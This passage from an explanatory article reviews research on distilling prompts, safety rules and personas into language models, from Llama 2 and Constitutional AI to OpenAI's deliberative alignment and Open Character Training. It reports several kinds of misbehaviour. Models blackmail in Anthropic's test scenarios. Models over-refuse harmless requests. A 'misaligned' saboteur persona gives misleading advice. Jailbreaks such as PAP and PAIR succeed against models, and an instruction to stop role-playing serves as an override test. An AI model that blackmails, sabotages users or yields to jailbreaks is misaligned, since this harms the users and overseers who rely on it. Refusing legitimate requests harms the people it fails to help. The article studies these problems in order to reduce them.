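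With Gemma, however, the menu-trained models did as well as or better than the distilled ones in the new formats. The distilled Gemma students' caution about money carried over strongly to hours of computing time, but only weakly to lives saved or to a user's money. Training on the same 960 situations thus carried over to different cases in different models, so a developer who changes the base model would have to test the unfamiliar cases again.

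## Distilling prompts that state safety rules and values

A speaking style shows in nearly every answer, but a rule applies only to some requests. Suppose the library adds "Never tell anyone what another reader has borrowed" to Marlow's prompt. The rule doesn't affect how Marlow answers a question about publishers, but when someone asks what a neighbour has been reading, Marlow has to recognise that the rule applies and decline.

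The teacher's answers alone may not show which rule produced them. If every training question about loans comes from someone curious about a neighbour, the teacher declines them all, as it would under the stricter rule "Never discuss anyone's loans." The refusals are the same under either rule, so a student trained only on them cannot learn whether to help readers who ask for a list of their own loans.

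In 2023 developers focused on choosing suitable requests and discarding bad answers. In late 2024 OpenAI published a method that also keeps the teacher's reasoning in the training text, including the rules the teacher relied on.

### Llama 2's safety preprompt

Meta distilled safety prompts into Llama 2-Chat, the assistant models it released in July 2023. In *Llama 2* (2023), the company describes starting with adversarial requests that annotators had written to draw out unsafe answers. The team put a short "preprompt", such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before each request and had the model answer. It then removed the preprompt and fine-tuned the model on the requests and answers. The team made other preprompts from a template by swapping in adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise", which it expected the model to associate with good conduct.

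Meta also tried a more specific preprompt, which came closer to stating rules. Annotators had labelled each request with a type of risk, so Meta could add instructions for answering that type. For misinformation, the instructions were to refute the false claim, supply evidence with sources and suggest further reading. Meta scored the answers with a safety reward model it had trained on people's choices of the safest answer. The generic preprompt raised the scores, and the specific instructions raised them further.

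The model did not always follow the instructions. In Meta's example, the prompt asks for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. With the misinformation instructions, the model refused, citing its "programming rules", and recommended fact-checking, but it neither refuted the claim nor gave any evidence. With the generic preprompt, it at least stated that the landing was real. A student trained on the first answer would learn to cite rules that are not in its input.

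Meta found that the preprompts could make answers worse. With harmless requests they led to more needless refusals, so the team used only adversarial ones. Even then, a preprompt could turn a good answer into a vague one full of general warnings. The team therefore compared each answer $y_C$ written with the preprompt against an answer $y_0$ written without it, and kept $y_C$ only if

$$r(x, y_C) > r(x, y_0)$$

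where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer to request $x$. The student learned from the prompted teacher only on requests where the reward model preferred the teacher's answer.

Meta justified this filter by showing that the preprompt greatly improved answers with low initial scores and sometimes harmed those with high ones. Part of that pattern would appear even if the preprompt did nothing. Scores vary between attempts, so an unusually bad answer will probably be followed by a better one. Keeping the better of two attempts also raises the average score, by 0.56 standard deviations if both scores come independently from the same normal distribution. The comparison between the generic and specific preprompts avoids this problem, but it relies on the same reward model that selected the training data.

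When trained with the full set of safety data, Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. It refused far more often on 210 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as one for a recipe called Christmas Crack. These published rates cover all of the model's safety training together and do not isolate the effect of distillation.

Nor do Meta's safety results show how much of the preprompt's effect remained in the weights. According to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Meta ran all the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt in the model's input. That prompt became the default in the official code, and Meta removed it after launch because it made the model less helpful. (Another Llama 2 technique, Ghost Attention, was meant to make instructions last through a conversation.)

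### Dromedary's sixteen principles

Sun, Shen and colleagues used a prompt that stated its principles explicitly (*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2023). Like the HHH prompt, it was meant to turn a plain pretrained model, in this case LLaMA-65b, into an assistant. They called the result Dromedary.

The prompt contained 16 principles and five worked examples and was more than 1,700 tokens long. Some principles concerned values, such as discouraging illegal or harmful activity, and others concerned working habits, such as reasoning step by step. Each example included "internal thoughts" in which the assistant picked the principles that applied. In one example, a user asked who was president in 2025. In its internal thoughts, the assistant noted that its knowledge ended in 2021 and chose the principles on helpfulness, candour and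 outdated knowledge. It then told the user about this limit and suggested checking a current source.

The model also wrote the training questions, starting from 175 handwritten tasks. Sun and colleagues added 20 kinds of question that a model with fixed knowledge tends to get wrong, such as those requiring legal expertise or real-time information. They removed low-quality and repeated questions, and the prompted model answered the rest. They then fine-tuned the original model on the questions and final answers. They left out the principles, examples and internal thoughts, so the training data did not state which principle had led to an answer.

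Sun and colleagues report that the student did better than the prompted model on alignment benchmarks. But its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question. They therefore distilled a second time, prompting the student for thorough answers and training the original LLaMA model on them.

The table shows both stages. Askell and colleagues wrote the HHH questions in 2021. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

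| Test | Original LLaMA | After first distillation | After second distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH questions, harmlessness | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HHH questions, honesty | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| HHH questions, all | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful but uninformative | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

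The first distillation made many more answers truthful, but most of the additional truthful answers told the user little, which resembles the vagueness that Meta saw in Llama 2. The second distillation partly fixed this, but scores on multiple-choice tests fell, which Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". On the HHH questions, the drop is two percentage points, or about four of 221 answers, which could easily be chance.

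Sun and colleagues also noticed that Dromedary sometimes made up information, which violated its principles. They left it to later work to determine what each of the 16 principles contributed.

### Constitutional AI's revisions

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published five months before Dromedary, applies its principles after the model has answered. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Given a principle, the assistant criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it to advise against the plan. The student trains only on the request and the rewritten answer.

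The resemblance to context distillation is easiest to see in a formula. Let $c$ be the principle, $y_0$ the first answer, $z$ the criticism and $p_H$ the helpful assistant that writes all the text. After one round, the student's target distribution for the revised answer $y_1$ is

$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,y_0,\,z}\big[p_H(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c, z)\big]$$

Context distillation gives the teacher the same extra prompt every time, whereas the extra input in Constitutional AI varies and includes the model's own draft.

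The draft gives the assistant a specific fault to correct, and Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful when the assistant criticised the draft before rewriting it. But the assistant must follow instructions well enough to criticise its own work, so they started with one they had already trained to be helpful. Sun and colleagues could start with a plain pretrained model because their prompt included examples to imitate.

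The methods also differ in how many principles affect each answer. Dromedary's prompt contained all 16 every time, and the model chose among them. Constitutional AI drew one of its own 16 at random in each of four rounds, so any particular principle influenced only about a quarter of the training answers. This matters little for a broad principle against anything harmful, unethical or illegal, but a narrow rule such as Marlow's would often be missing when it was needed. But Constitutional AI's list can be as long as the developer likes, while Dromedary's principles all had to fit in the input. Sun and colleagues point out that Claude's constitution already had at least 58 rules in 2023.

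Fidelity is also harder to define for Constitutional AI because no single prompted model produces the distribution $q$, whereas a distilled Marlow can be compared with the prompted Marlow. Researchers therefore judge the trained model's quality instead, as Anthropic did using crowdworkers.

### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the following procedure:

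1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It sorts safety-related requests into categories and puts the part of its safety specification for that category in the system prompt. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the specification scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the system prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.
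5. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning further, using the same reward model.

Steps 2 to 4 are context distillation with sampled text and a filter. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses that name for them too. For a request $x$ in category $k$, with reasoning $z$, answer $y$ and rules $C_k$, the fine-tuning loss is

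$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\,\sim\,p_0(\cdot \mid C_k, x),\ \text{kept}}\big[\log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Dromedary's training had no counterpart to the first term, because Sun and colleagues deleted the internal thoughts. Here the reasoning often refers to the rules, so training makes the student more likely to recall a rule when a request calls for it. This partly trains the student on the prompt's own text, which Askell and colleagues had advised against. But the text now appears between a request it governs and an answer that complies with it, so the student also practises applying the rule. In the library example, the reasoning could mention that the rule covers other readers' loans, which is unclear from the refusals alone.

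OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher. The user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find the user. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls a policy against helping people break the law and refuses, even though its input contains no policy. This one example shows that the model can recall a rule, but not how often it recalls the right one or recalls it accurately.

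In OpenAI's comparison, the o1 models did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models differed in many ways besides safety training, and o1 had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show what the distillation step achieved.

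OpenAI contrasts its method with Constitutional AI, which it says uses the principles only to generate training labels, so the model never learns their content. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment more simply as Constitutional AI with a chain of thought. Both descriptions are fair. Both methods hide the written rules from the student, and they differ mainly in whether the training text keeps the reasoning about those rules. If Anthropic had trained its model to write the criticism before the revised answer, its supervised stage would have been much closer to OpenAI's.

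Other researchers soon built similar datasets for open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SafeChain and STAR-1, which pair harmful requests with detailed reasoning and clear refusals.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In Anthropic's May 2026 work on blackmail scenarios, described earlier, Kutasov and colleagues tried several system prompts that the student did not see. Separate prompts covered honesty, transparency, deference to people, social norms, uncertainty and unjust rules, but a prompt combining these themes worked best. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well.

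For the ethical advice questions, the instructions came from Anthropic's constitution. Claude wrote its first answer with the passage on safety in its system prompt, before the rewriting step described earlier. The pipeline therefore combines context distillation with a revision step like Constitutional AI's, but without a separate written critique.

Anthropic also tested the reverse arrangement, training the student on well-behaved answers that followed a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. It reports that this reduced misbehaviour more than the original arrangement did. The result fits Snell and colleagues' account, in which training moves the difference between the two templates into the weights. To behave well despite a ruthless prompt, the student has to learn a tendency towards good behaviour that is strong enough to override the prompt.

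Before teaching the model to chat, Anthropic also trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. Claude wrote the documents, including blog posts and podcast transcripts, with the constitution's full text in its input, and a pretrained model wrote the stories. In one experiment, a large set of documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. This is consistent with the 2021 warning about training on a prompt's text, because the model learned from hundreds of millions of tokens of varied discussion and narrative instead of one short document. The documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

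Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has applied the techniques in their post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They do not say how much of those models' training data came from answers written with instructions or the constitution in context. OpenAI's 2024 announcement covers the o-series, so it is not evidence of how the company trained its later models.

Public accounts of character training contain less detail about this step. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell, who describes the training Anthropic introduced with Claude 3 as a variant of Constitutional AI. The model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert considers character training largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

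### Whether the student learns the rules

OpenAI says that fine-tuning on this data teaches a model both the content of the specification and how to reason about it. If so, training that includes the reasoning should help more than training on correct answers alone, and the benefit should extend to requests unlike those in the training data.

Anthropic's results support the first prediction. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with test-like dilemmas, the model behaved well in every training transcript. Training on transcripts written with the combined instructions still lowered misbehaviour further, to about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent for transcripts written without them. The result was similar when both sets had 8,000 transcripts. The hidden reasoning mode was off, so the student learned from explanations in the visible answers, which discussed ethical obligations more fully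 when the instructions were present. The instructions may also have changed the answers' tone or length, so the stated reasons may not explain the whole difference.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results when they replicated OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure on small open models in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They used harmful requests in 12 categories. The teacher saw detailed rules for the relevant category, and GPT-4o filtered its output down to 500 examples. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same requests, paired with either a standard refusal or reasoning based on a short general principle and some example cases.

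They then tested the models with two kinds of jailbreak. PAP wraps a request in a persuasive pretext, and PAIR uses another model to keep rewording the request until it works. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Training text | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.4 | 44.4 | 48.7 | 84.0 |
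| Standard refusal | 9.0 | 37.1 | 6.1 | 51.4 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 15.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning from example cases | 12.2 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 78.6 |

The standard refusal worked better than reasoning from detailed rules in all four columns, even though it contains no rule. But the models trained on it also refused many harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly in this table, so resistance to attack alone does not show that a model has learned a rule. The case-based reasoning did better than the detailed rules on both attacks and harmless requests, which suggests that these models learned more from examples of judgement than from a long list of rules.

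Jin and colleagues also tested the original models with the detailed rules in their input, so recovery scores can be calculated. The next table gives the scores for Deepthought-8B, a model trained to reason before answering.

| Type of request | Unprompted | Rules in the prompt | Trained on reasoning from rules | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.72 |
| PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 39.7 | 0.41 |
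| PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 79.9 | 0.14 |

The student kept most of the rules' benefit on plain harmful requests but little of it under the PAIR attack. A model that had learned the rules should have kept more under the attack, though 500 examples may have been too few, and the training did not prepare the student for disguised requests. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompted model saw the rules for all 12 categories, while the teacher saw only the relevant ones. The score of 0.14 is especially uncertain because it depends on a four-point difference.

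Putting the rules in Llama-3-8B's prompt made attacks more successful, raising the PAIR success rate from 44 to 78 percent, so the model has no meaningful recovery score under attack. The trained student was safer than both the original and the prompted model, with a PAIR success rate of 38 percent. Faithfully copying such a teacher could have made the student less safe. GPT-4o's filter may have prevented that. It may also have helped that the teacher was given narrower rules and no jailbreaks when it wrote the training answers.

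The reasoning may not need to contain much about the rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a comparison of fine-tuning data in which simple reasoning gave safety comparable to that from more elaborate reasoning. If most of the safety gains come from briefly considering whether a request is harmful, they do not show that a model has learned the specification.

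Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what students keep from before the training. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six non-reasoning models as students, and filtered the teachers' output with a safety classifier. Larger teachers wrote safer training answers but did not always produce safer students. Weak teachers did more damage to the students' other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student lost about half its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

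The students still gave unsafe answers, often after writing out the kind of safety reasoning they had learned. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer got safe ones more than half the time. A student can therefore learn to discuss a rule without reliably acting on it.

The trained student was also closer to the original model on its unsafe answers, with lower KL divergence and more similar internal activations. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose, out of eight answers, the one whose activations differed most from the original model's. This cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 percent across three safety tests, but it also lowered scores on two general tests by 8 and 11 percent. Choosing at random made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. The method still worked after reinforcement learning,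 which suggests that the later training had not removed the old behaviour either.

A model can also know the rules without holding them as its own values. In Anthropic's experiments, models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less, although the amount of training text varied too and may explain both. But even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the Claude persona.

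A more direct test would use the two library rules. A developer could distil each rule into a separate student, using only questions about other people's loans, which both teachers would always refuse to answer. If the students then respond differently to readers who ask about their own loans, they must have learned the rules from the teachers' reasoning.

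## Whether a distilled character resists pressure better than a prompted one

A novelist who dislikes Marlow's answer might write, "Stop playing a librarian and reply the way you normally would." If Marlow is only described in the prompt, the model still has an ordinary manner to go back to, but if he has been trained into the weights, his manner may be the ordinary one. Developers who prefer training to prompting often do so because they expect a prompted character to be a role the model can drop and a trained character to be its default.

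Maiya and colleagues compare prompted and distilled characters to an actor's behaviour on and off the stage. They hypothesise that a trait learned deeply enough should replace the model's expectation of how the assistant behaves when it is not playing a role. Prompted models often keep the role separate from the assistant's usual behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B readily took on human roles when prompted, but when asked whether it was a large language model, it said that it was and that it was also an engineer.

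Several tests could show whether a character is the model's default or a role it is playing. A default character should persist when the model is told to stop role-playing. It should also return in the next reply when the conversation so far is in the model's old manner, and appear when the prompt leaves the manner open. If training has changed what the model treats as true, the model should defend the character's opinions against objections and reason from them on new questions.

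### Training eleven characters

Open Character Training, which Maiya and colleagues published in November 2025, is the most direct experiment on this question. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (a candid assistant that puts humanity first) and misaligned (a saboteur whose advice only looks helpful).

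The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already trained as assistants. The teacher was GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model. Its system prompt contained the constitution, gave the assistant a name, called it a new AI system and told it not to disclose or comment on its traits. The researchers also wrote the opening of the teacher's hidden reasoning, so that the teacher began by considering how to express those traits. They removed the prompt and the reasoning before training.

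The questions came from the general dataset LIMA and the trait-specific set mentioned earlier. Each student answered the same questions without the constitution, and DPO trained it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. This stage used about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

In the second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the distilled model wrote about itself. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts, which included requests for a Wikipedia-style biography, a diary entry and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens.

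The model wrote these transcripts with the constitution in its input, and the researchers removed the constitution before training. The second stage is therefore also context distillation, in which the distilled model, prompted with the constitution, is its own teacher.

### Instructions to stop role-playing

Maiya and colleagues tested the characters under pressure by adding one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 questions from a dataset they had not used in training. They compared four versions of each model: one with the constitution in its prompt, one with activation steering, one after distillation alone and one after both stages. A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from.

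They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two proportions. For a given persona, precision $P$ is the share of answers the classifier assigns to it that really belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of its answers that the classifier finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 11 personas gives about 0.09.

The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering resisted pressure much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models scored highest on average, and the full method scored higher than distillation alone.

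The instructions test obedience as well as depth of character. One tells the model to ignore any earlier stylistic instructions. A prompted model that drops its persona is obeying, because this cancels the constitution in its prompt, whereas a trained model has no earlier instruction to ignore. Another asks the model to try very hard to respond neutrally. This is a reasonable request, yet a model that refuses it by staying sarcastic passes the test. A developer might well want Marlow to stay honest under this sort of pressure but still be able to write a neutral press release.

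If the prompted teacher drops the character when ordered to stop role-playing, a perfect copy would too. A student can therefore stay in character longer than its teacher only by copying it imperfectly, which is easiest if the training questions contain few such orders. If a developer added more of them, along with the prompted teacher's answers, the student would learn to break character when the teacher does.

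### Continuing after an ordinary reply

In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. The table gives the F1 scores from Maiya and colleagues, averaged over the personas.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

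This test is cleaner in one respect, because the user never asks for a neutral style and the model can stay in character without disobeying the user. It measures what introspection adds to distillation, but it doesn't include a prompted model, so it can't show whether distillation, with or without introspection, resists pressure better than a prompt.

The gain from introspection is large, and GLM 4.5 Air wrote none of the text for that stage. The cause of the gain is less clear. Every distillation example was a single question and answer, so the students first practiced staying in character over several turns when they talked with copies of themselves. The introspection stage also more than doubled the amount of training text. Maiya and colleagues suspect that the transcripts teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out, and they suggest varying the amount, diversity and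 source of the transcripts to find out.

A later workshop paper, *Side Effects of Character Training*, tracked the loving version of Qwen through distillation and then introspection. Much of the increase in lovingness appeared during distillation, though some versions saved partway through that stage scored higher than the one saved at its end. The model scored highest after introspection. These results are consistent with distillation supplying most of the trait and introspection making it steadier, but one persona in one model is weak evidence.

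### Coherence, preferences and benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of answers and pick the more coherent one, given the intended persona. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table shows how often the fully trained model won.

| Opponent | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompted | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
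| Same model, steered | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Same model, distillation only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5 percent against prompting has a standard error of 6.2 points, so training and prompting could be tied. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma, when prompted, exaggerates the personas less than the other two models do. If so, the advantage of training depends heavily on how well a model can act on the prompt.

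GLM was both the teacher and the judge, so any bias toward its own style would favor the trained models over the prompted and steered ones. Such a bias would affect the bottom row less, because both models in each pair were trained on GLM's answers.

A separate experiment measured which traits the models choose for themselves. The system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, which included "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed the model to adopt one without revealing its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then inferred the choice from the model's answer to an ordinary question. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating chess players get from wins and losses.

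The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also made models less likely to choose opposing traits, such as arrogance for the loving persona, although the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. This is good evidence that training changed the models' default behaviour, since their input contained no description of the persona. But three students that copy one teacher's version of the same constitution should become more alike even if the change is shallow. The experiment also compares trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't show how putting the constitution in the prompt would have affected the rankings.

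Finally, the researchers ran three of the personas on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The averages below come from their scores.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

The misaligned persona did worst in every model. With it, Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9. Maiya and colleagues think this may be the persona working as designed, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. They call the other changes minimal, which slightly understates them. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one, drops several times the standard error of 1.2. A gain of more than ten points on another test, WinoGrande, offsets these drops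 in the average.

### A better teacher or a better method?

The main weakness of the comparison with prompting is that it changes both the method and the model that supplies the behavior. The baseline is a small model prompted to follow the constitution, while the trained model is the same small model after learning from a much larger one that follows it well.

| | Small model interprets the constitution | GLM 4.5 Air interprets the constitution |
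|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt | Tested | Not tested |
| Constitution trained into the small model | Not tested | Tested |

Comparing the two tested cells cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of a better teacher. Filling in the lower left cell would require distilling each small model from a prompted copy of itself, and filling in the upper right would require giving the prompted GLM 4.5 Air the same eight instructions to stop role-playing.

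Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, explains that the team found the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, excellent at following the constitutions. *A list of research directions in character training* describes the first stage as distillation from a stronger teacher.

*Side Effects of Character Training* compared the released Qwen models with the original Qwen prompted with the same constitutions. It had a group of models, including three from leading laboratories, judge one another's answers to moral dilemmas, and converted the verdicts into Elo scores for each trait. Training on the mathematical constitution raised Qwen's score for that trait by 223 points, while putting the constitution in the prompt lowered it by 26. Prompting was also weak for the loving and misaligned personas, but it worked very well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm. If a prompted model barely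 shows a trait to begin with, its failure to show that trait under pressure is weak evidence about prompting in general.

The confound is probably more serious for coherence than for resistance. A capable teacher writes better answers, and a student that copies them will sound more coherent. Skilled answers to ordinary questions seem less likely to teach a student to ignore orders to drop the persona. The student's advantage in resistance may come mostly from having no prompt to override.

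Dhoot and colleagues avoided the problem by using a frozen copy of each student's starting model as the teacher. As described earlier, their best Qwen students followed the risk-averse constitution more reliably than their own prompted teachers when the format of the question changed. So a distilled character can hold up better than a prompted one without help from a stronger model, at least when the question format changes. The study did not test whether the models would keep the character when told to abandon it. It also found that constitutions written as statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better in all four models than constitutions written as procedures for particular situations. This fits the idea that training works best when it describes who the assistant is.

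Maiya and colleagues warn that using models to judge other models may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and more judges. They also note that limited computing power kept all their student models below 10 billion parameters. Lambert, a co-author, says the classifier method needs more work but was the best available without established tests. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now repeats the finding that training is more robust than prompting, but that is not independent support.

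### Defending a character's beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black, an independent group, tried the method on a larger model in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They gave 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and a generic Renaissance adviser, to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. For each persona, they collected claims that are now known to be false but that the person would probably have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light.

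They placed one of these claims in the conversation as the model's first answer. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model recorded whether the persona stood by the claim. In a second test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge checked whether the model used the claim in its reasoning.

| Training | Llama defends claim | Llama reasons from it | Qwen defends claim | Qwen reasons from it |
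|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 41.6% | 53.8% |

Prompted models without training defended the claims less often than either trained group. All the trained models had the persona prompt in their input during these tests, so the experiment measures what training adds to a prompt, not how well a distilled character resists pressure without one.

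A capable teacher alone is not enough to make a character resist pressure. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to play each persona, wrote the 300 answers for ordinary fine-tuning, so those students also learned from a stronger model, yet they gave way when challenged. Models trained on more data, with 4,000 or about 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace and gentler training settings, still defended at most 10 percent of the claims. Open Character Training differed in several other ways, including its written constitution, the rejected answers and the introspection stage, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not test these separately.

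Some of the extra firmness was general stubbornness. The researchers also tested false claims that the historical figure would have rejected, on the same topics. The fine-tuned Llama defended 0.5 percent of these, and the character-trained one defended 13.5 percent. That is still far below the 62.3 percent for the character's own beliefs, so most of the effect is specific to those beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues also used linear probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. They scaled the scores so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05, and Open Character Training raised it by 0.12. The shift is real but small, and the researchers caution that such probes may detect plausibility instead of belief. The character-trained Llama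 also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

A model can give up a belief and stay in character. The fine-tuned models often retracted a claim while still speaking as the historical figure. Marlow could likewise admit to being wrong about publishers while still speaking as Marlow, and in his case that would count as success.

### When prompts hold

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Berczi and colleagues, whose prompted Voldemort in GPT-4.1 scored higher on identity than their fine-tuned version. The identity score includes several attempts to break the persona, such as asking the model to step out of any character and say who it is. Prompting did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every part of the score, for both Voldemort and Stalin. Three rewordings of the Voldemort prompt that kept the instruction to stay in character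 scored between 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.72 for fine-tuning.

A reader of the study, sceptical because of Open Character Training's results, asked whether larger models simply follow system prompts better. That may be part of the explanation, since a prompted Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96. The two studies also measured different things. Berczi and colleagues mainly asked the models who they were, while Maiya and colleagues looked for a persona's style in answers to ordinary questions. The fine-tuned Voldemort is also a poor proxy for a distilled persona because its training had no constitution or introspection stage.

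Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest how a prompted character can keep its identity firmly yet remain shallow. Their prompted Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the historical figure but rarely defended the figure's beliefs. A system prompt that orders the model to answer every later question in character can make it keep the name under pressure. The model then keeps the name by obeying the developer over the user, which requires no change in its default behavior.

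Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the prompted personas, with an identity score of only 0.35. It rarely refused the questions and mostly kept answering as Claude. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training protects the default persona. If so, a trained character withstood a prompt, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Opposing prompts, new formats and further training

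*Side Effects of Character Training* tested opposing prompts by giving the Qwen models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned each of the three constitutions in turn as a system prompt. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each trait came from the training and how much from the prompt.

| Trait scored | Due to training | Due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
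| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |

A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, while a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. The paper treats this as encouraging for safety and attributes it to Qwen's earlier training as a harmless assistant. But the misaligned constitution had little effect as a prompt even on the original Qwen, so it was a weak test of the loving model's resistance. A stronger hostile prompt might have produced a different result.

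A change of format can weaken a trained character even when no one argues against it. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a small replication on the forum LessWrong, tested ten of the personas with the released models and classifiers. In chat, the fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.91. These are close to the original second-turn scores, although the replication used first replies. The models then worked as agents with tools and sent an email at the end of each task. F1 on the text of the emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Models with distillation alone scored between 0.18 and 0.26, so introspection helped here too.

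The replication did not test prompted models, which might have done no better. A commenter also noted that the models may tone down their character in any email, even one written in a chat. Either way, a developer who wants Marlow to stay in character in letters to library members would need to check those letters.

Further training is harder to resist. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reinforcement learning rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60 percent of new disguised requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. After 120 steps the two rates were about equal, and putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals.

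## Long conversations and prompts added after distillation

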